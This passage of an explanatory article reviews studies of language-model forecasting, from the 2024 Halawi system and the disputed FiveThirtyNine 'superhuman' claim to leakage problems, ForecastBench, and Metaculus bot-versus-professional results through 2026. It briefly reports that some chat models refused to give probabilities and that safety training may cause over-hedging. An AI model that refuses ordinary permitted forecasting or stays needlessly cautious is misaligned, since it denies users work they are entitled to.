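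where B_c and B_s are the two separate scores and D is the average of (f_s − f_c)². The more the two disagree, the larger the last term. With w = 0.2, the first two terms come to 0.155, so D has to be about 0.056 to bring the score down to 0.146. That corresponds to a typical disagreement of about 0.24. The system was therefore doing more than echoing the crowd. The gain of 0.003 is small, though, about the size of the standard error on the crowd's score.

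### Hedging near 0 and 1

The system did worst relative to the crowd when the crowd was nearly certain. It rarely gave very low probabilities, even with strong evidence. On the validation set, events it rated very unlikely happened less often than it predicted, and events it rated very likely happened more often.

On the McCarthy question, the crowd's forecast had fallen to 1% by November 30, for a Brier score of 0.0001. The response of 0.20 scored 0.04. That difference is larger than the average gap of 0.03 between system and crowd, so a habit of answering 0.20 when 0.01 is justified can explain much of the average gap.

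Halawi and colleagues suspect that safety training is the cause, though they didn't test this. Companies train chat models to be cautious, and some of the models refused to give a probability for certain questions.

Readers of the forum post offered other explanations. One suggested that averaging several forecasts pulls the result towards the middle, and asked whether the researchers had tried pushing the combined forecast back towards 0 or 1, which they hadn't. Averaging can't be the whole explanation, because the McCarthy response was already at 0.20 before any averaging. Another reader thought the model had failed to reason about time. It had news from November 30 and a deadline on November 30, yet it treated the resignation as something that might still happen in the usual way. Halawi and colleagues called this a good point and warned against drawing strong conclusions from a few hand-picked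 examples.

The selection of training examples may also have contributed. If the crowd says 1% and the event doesn't happen, only a forecast below 1% beats the crowd. Models that avoid such low numbers would add few examples of justified near-certainty to the training data. If the event does happen, any forecast from just above 1% up to 16% passes the filter. Questions on which the crowd was confident would then appear in the training data mostly in the rare cases where the crowd was wrong.

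Besides being too cautious, the model could misread its sources. Another published response concerns whether the film *Barbie* would earn at least twice as much as *Oppenheimer* on their opening weekend in the United States. The news summaries contained projections made before the release. The model treated these as reported results and gave a probability of 0.95, while the crowd gave 0.73. The question resolved No.

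### The claim to surpass the crowd

People on forecasting platforms choose which questions to answer and when. Halawi and colleagues argue that the system should be allowed to choose too. They set three conditions based on where it did best relative to the crowd on the validation set: the crowd's forecast is between 0.3 and 0.7, the date is one of the first three, and the search has found at least five relevant articles. They then applied these conditions to the test set. The table's last column is a plain average of the system's and the crowd's forecasts, except in the first row, where the crowd has four-fifths of the weight.

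| Forecasts included | System | Crowd | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.179 | 0.149 | 0.146 |
| Crowd between 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.238 | 0.240 | 0.233 |
| First three dates | 0.186 | 0.162 | 0.159 |
| At least five relevant articles | 0.175 | 0.142 | 0.140 |
| All three conditions | 0.240 | 0.247 | 0.237 |

When all three conditions held, which was the case for 22% of the forecasts, the system beat the crowd by 0.007. Both scores are close to 0.25, so neither forecaster showed much skill on these questions.

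The comparison also puts the crowd at a disadvantage, because the first condition removes every forecast in which the crowd was confident, and those forecasts account for its good overall score. Even a perfectly calibrated crowd would score 0.21 to 0.25 on average when its forecasts lie between 0.3 and 0.7. The system's forecasts are not restricted in this way. The first condition is the only one of the three that puts the system ahead by itself.

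The statistical evidence is weak as well. The researchers call the result significant because the difference exceeds 1.5 standard errors, but the usual standard is about two. They also acknowledge that their standard errors are probably too small, since forecasts on the same question at different dates aren't independent. When the crowd was unsure, the system scored 0.199 on the validation set against the crowd's 0.246. On the test set, the lead shrank from 0.047 to 0.002, which suggests that much of it was chance.

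When a crowd is unsure, the system's forecast is about as good as the crowd's, and averaging the two improves on both. But the system needs the crowd's forecast to identify these cases, so selective forecasting can supplement human forecasters but can't replace them.

In September 2024, FutureSearch, an AI forecasting company, criticised this paper and three others in a post called *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*. The company declared a conflict of interest, because much of its own work would be obsolete if simple systems built on language models could forecast at a superhuman level. It called the paper by Halawi and colleagues by far the best of the four, with a serious method and a real news search. Its main objection was that the title and conclusions could mislead readers about how close the system had come.

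FutureSearch based this objection on the paper's own standard. Halawi and colleagues call a difference of more than 0.02 a large margin when they compare unaided models with the no-skill score of 0.25, yet they describe the system as near the crowd when it trails by 0.03. Both numbers are in the paper, so the company's commercial interest doesn't affect this point. Whether 0.03 counts as near depends on the starting point. The system closes about 70% of the gap between the no-skill score and the crowd's score, but only half of the gap between the best unaided model's score and the crowd's.

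A second criticism was mistaken. FutureSearch cited an example on page 25 as evidence of poor search because it lists only links to YouTube and to Twitter posts. That page of the first version shows the dataset entry for the Starship question. Halawi and colleagues had extracted the links from the question's background and comments, not from the results of the system's news search.

Commenters also discussed whether the crowd is a fair standard. FutureSearch would call a system human-level only if it matched the crowd on many randomly selected questions from a good platform. One commenter objected that the crowd routinely performs at a superhuman level, and a reply on the company's behalf agreed that the standard is high. The 2024 system didn't meet it. The system may still have been better than many individual forecasters, but the study didn't compare it with individuals.

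In the first version of the abstract, from February 2024, Halawi and colleagues wrote that the system surpasses the crowd "in some settings". The PDF in the NeurIPS proceedings has the same phrase, but the abstract on the conference's web page has "in a certain relaxed setting" instead. The second wording is more accurate, because the system had a better Brier score than the crowd on the test set only where the researchers had selected cases in which the crowd was uncertain. This leaves aside the four questions from INFER, which are too few to mean much.

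## Testing claims that AI forecasts as well as people

Halawi and colleagues had described their system as forecasting nearly as well as the crowd. Six months later, on September 8, 2024, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, presented a bot called FiveThirtyNine. *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (Phan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) described the bot as superhuman.

FiveThirtyNine was OpenAI's GPT-4o with a news search and a long prompt, but no extra training. The prompt had the model follow much the same steps as the 2024 system. The Center tested it on 177 Metaculus questions about events after October 2023, GPT-4o's stated knowledge cut-off. It restricted the search to articles published before a certain date. The bot was 87.7% accurate and the crowd 87.0%. The Center argued that crowds of experienced forecasters are mostly superhuman, so a bot that equals them is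 superhuman too.

If accuracy here means the share of forecasts on the right side of 0.5, the bot's lead comes to about one question. Accuracy also ignores confidence, since forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 count the same. By Brier score, the crowd was ahead: *AI forecasting in 2026* gives 0.0952 for the crowd and 0.0999 for the bot's raw forecasts. The bot led, with 0.0934, only after Platt scaling, which turns each forecast p into a new forecast p′ by the rule

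ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a · ln(p / (1 − p)) + b.

Researchers choose a and b to fit known outcomes. With a = 2 and b = 0, a forecast of 0.20 becomes about 0.06, so the method can correct forecasts that are too close to 0.5. The method is a legitimate part of a forecasting system, but the Center didn't apply it to the crowd's forecasts.

### Halawi's replication

Halawi ran the Center's code, with the same models, prompts and search, on 324 other questions, all opened after November 2023. The bot scored 0.195 and the crowd 0.141, so the bot was only about halfway from the no-skill score of 0.25 to the crowd's score.

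Halawi's first objection to the original test was about GPT-4o's knowledge cut-off. The model knew that Mike Johnson had replaced Kevin McCarthy as Speaker of the House, which happened at the end of October 2023, and the Metaculus dataset included a question about it. The example shows that questions about events close to the cut-off are unsafe to use, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI's date was wrong, because a cut-off of "October 2023" could include the end of that month.

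The cut-off may not explain the whole difference between the two tests. The crowd scored 0.095 on the Center's questions and 0.141 on Halawi's, so Halawi's were harder to predict. Halawi also kept the Center's news search. If that search let through articles containing later information, it could have helped the bot in both tests.

One commenter on the forum LessWrong thought the replication's results were so bad that someone else should review the method or repeat the experiment before anyone relied on it. The request was reasonable, because Halawi had built a competing system and had published the check as a thread on X, with far less detail than a paper. A gap of 0.054 over 324 questions is unlikely to be luck, but a mistake in the set-up could also cause one. FutureSearch was similarly critical of the Center's claim in *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*.

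Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center and co-wrote the announcement, stood by the word "superhuman". A co-author of the report also replied that the team had screened out leaked information more rigorously than critics assumed. In the announcement, Phan and colleagues say that by "superhuman" they mean accuracy around crowd level, and that people likewise call image classifiers superhuman even though doctored images can fool them. They also concede that the bot's probabilities are not always consistent. One user asked it whether Iran would possess a nuclear weapon before 2030 and got 35%, then asked about 2040 and got 30%. Anything that happens before 2030 also happens before 2040, so the second probability should have been at least 35%.

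### How backtests leak

Daniel Paleka and three colleagues examined this kind of testing more generally in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. One problem is that search engines often get dates wrong, because publishers update pages without changing the publication date, and comments or sidebars show recent material beside old articles. The researchers searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organisation that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and restricted the results to the months before October. They still got a page dated January 2024 that highlighted the prize.

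A reader of the Center's announcement found the same fault using one of the Center's own examples, a possible Israeli attack on Iran. With Google's results limited to before October 2023, the top article was dated August 2022 but contained updates from April 2024. The Center's code checked for tags showing when a page was last updated, and it filtered out articles that obviously contained later information. But filtering can also introduce bias, because an article may have pointed towards the wrong outcome before its publisher updated it. Removing that article means the bot doesn't see a misleading source that a forecaster would have seen at the time.

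Even if every page were correctly dated, today's search engine would still rank them, and its ranking can reflect later events. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results restricted to before 2020 and got pages about US politics, although the date had no strong link to politics until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. Results for "wuhan" from before December 2018 featured the city's Institute of Virology. If a predicted war breaks out, the articles that predicted it may rank higher afterwards. The bot then reads a selection of old articles that favours the right answer, and no filter on the articles' contents can detect this.

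Knowledge cut-offs are unreliable for testing forecasts because companies publish them to tell users when answers may be out of date. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o normally denied knowing of any meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in 2023. When the researchers told it that its cut-off was November 2023, it correctly gave the date as November 15. They add that the model could have guessed, because newspapers had discussed a November visit in October. Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve the problem. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a study that found a 52% gap in Brier score when models only pretended not to know. It is safer to use questions about events after the model's release.

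The choice of questions can also give away answers. Suppose researchers in 2025 test a model on a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could have resolved by 2025 only if the answer was No. The dataset in Halawi's 2024 study has the same flaw. One of its questions was whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. The dataset contains only questions that had resolved by January 2024, so the answer had to be Yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the dataset's questions resolved early in this way.

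A model could exploit this only if it knew that the questions had already resolved or had learned the pattern in training. The fine-tuned model in the 2024 system could have learned it, because all its training questions had resolved too. If the system had moved from 0.5 to certainty on 3.8% of the questions, its average Brier score would have improved by about 0.01, a third of its gap to the crowd. Nobody has shown that this happened. Paleka and colleagues say the flaws they describe make published results hard to trust, but they have no proof that any of the flaws inflated those results.

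### ForecastBench

Asking about events that haven't happened yet avoids these leaks, but researchers have to wait for the answers. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), which Halawi co-authored, takes this approach. An automated system adds new questions every night and issues a set of 1,000 every two weeks. Teams have 24 hours to submit their models' forecasts, too little time to answer by hand.

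About half of the questions, called market questions, come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets. The system creates the rest, called dataset questions, by filling in templates with regularly updated data. One such question is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a certain date. For each dataset question, forecasters give probabilities for eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead.

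The benchmark averages Brier scores separately for dataset and market questions, and the overall score is the mean of those two averages. Until a market question resolves, the benchmark scores each forecast against the crowd's latest forecast. This gives early results but rewards agreement with the crowd, so a model can do well on unresolved questions by looking up the market price instead of forecasting.

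For the first round, in July 2024, the researchers recruited 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters to answer questions from a random set of 200. The public had an hour for 20 questions. The superforecasters had nine days, and about halfway through they could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The table compares each group's median forecast with the best model.

| Forecaster | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall |
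|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| Public | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shown the crowd's forecast | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not shown it | 0.138 | 0.133 | 0.136 |

The superforecasters were clearly the most accurate. The best model did about as well as the public, but only when its prompt included the crowd's forecast on market questions. It was more accurate than the public on dataset questions and less accurate on market questions.

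The models used a reasoning prompt and a news search taken from Halawi's 2024 system. News had accounted for most of that system's improvement, but here it didn't help. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall score worsened from 0.122 to 0.127 when it received news in addition to the crowd's forecast. Half of the overall score came from dataset questions, where past figures may be more useful than articles. Models also did badly on questions about combinations of two events, which require judging whether one event makes the other more likely.

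Paleka and colleagues found fewer obvious leaks in ForecastBench than in other tests, but criticised its mix of questions. Half of the question bank comes from one database of armed conflicts and protests. Each test draws equally from every source, which reduces this imbalance, but the templates still cover a narrow range of questions.

### Parity with superforecasters

By October 2025, the public's median forecast had fallen from second place to 22nd on ForecastBench. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, then projected that models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

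In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system came from Cassi AI, and others came from xAI and Google DeepMind. Tests of whether the systems and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave p-values of 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the xAI and Google DeepMind systems. These p-values are too high to rule out equal accuracy, but they don't establish it.

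Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, the first named system to do so. The Institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill because they often concern one-off events. Dataset questions reward looking up figures and calculating base rates, where language models have an advantage.

Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, objected to the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts date from 2024, while the AI systems keep improving, and that superforecasters normally update their forecasts as news arrives. The Institute itself acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment also says the superforecasters worked largely alone, which seems to conflict with the group stage in the original study.

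A commenter on an earlier post about the benchmark, *How well can large language models predict the future*, made the opposite complaint, that the benchmark compares a single model with the median of a group. A group's median usually beats most of its members. The complaint applies less to Cassi's system, which combines forecasts from several models.

Today's systems also answer completely different questions from the ones the superforecasters faced, as Hatch, in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, notes for Good Judgment. ForecastBench therefore adjusts for difficulty. On a market question, it subtracts the market's own Brier score:

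adjusted score = (f − o)² − (m − o)²,

where f is the forecast, m is the market price on the day forecasts are due, and o is the outcome. A forecaster who copies that price scores zero, and a negative score means beating the market. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data, puts the superforecasters at −0.017 on the 57 market questions from their round that have resolved. Cassi's system scores −0.022. The 95% intervals, −0.035 to −0.002 and −0.040 to −0.006, overlap almost completely.

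The adjusted scores also help address another of Good Judgment's objections, that AI systems may just be copying market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. Dominus found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market, and that none did significantly better after correcting for the number of tests. Most systems would therefore have done better by copying the price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to showing that they could beat the market. Copying alone would not produce Cassi's score, although luck might have contributed.

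Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on decisions by the US Federal Reserve. An AI system matched the market while relying heavily on market-based trackers, whereas superforecasters had beaten the market. The test is a useful warning that an AI system may match the market by copying it, but it covers only one kind of question.

### Professionals and bots on the same questions

Metaculus tournaments avoid the problem of an old human baseline. Professional forecasters with strong records answer the same new questions as the bots in the same season, and Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. Metaculus reports that in spring 2026, 173 bots competed on 297 questions, and ten professionals answered 99 of them. Metaculus formed a bot team by combining the forecasts of the ten bots that did best on the questions the professionals hadn't answered.

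On a yes-or-no question, the head-to-head score is

100 · ln(p_bots / p_pros),

where each p is the probability that a team gave to what actually happened. A negative score means that the professionals did better. A score of −20 means that the bots gave the outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, for example 0.57 instead of 0.70. The figures through spring 2026 come from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, and those for the summer from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on December 1.

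| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

The summer interval is estimated from the reported p-value of 0.935. The professionals' lead of 0.26 points is therefore far too small to be evidence that they were better, but either side could still have a real advantage of several points. The improvement since spring is not significant, while the change between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is much clearer because those two intervals don't overlap.

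Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Only the best bots are close to the professionals; a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08. The questions also had to resolve within months, so the results provide little evidence about forecasts several years ahead.

In July 2026, Good Judgment could still say that Metaculus's professionals had led every published comparison by a large margin. That stopped being true in September, when the spring analysis appeared. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. By August 2026, he considered them close (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville 2026). At that time, bots held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus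 Cup, a tournament open to people and bots.

In early 2024, Halawi and colleagues expected language models to forecast at a human level "in the near future", but gave no date. For more than a year, the Metaculus results offered little support for this, and the professionals' lead was larger in mid-2025 than in 2024. The expectation now looks right, because within about two and a half years the best systems had come close to superforecasters and professionals, who are a much harder standard than typical human forecasters.

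Much of the progress came from better underlying models, as anticipated in the 2024 study, but the software around them still matters. Cassi's system follows much the same outline as Halawi's 2024 system. *AI forecasting in 2026* estimates that good software of this kind helps about as much as nine months of progress in the models.
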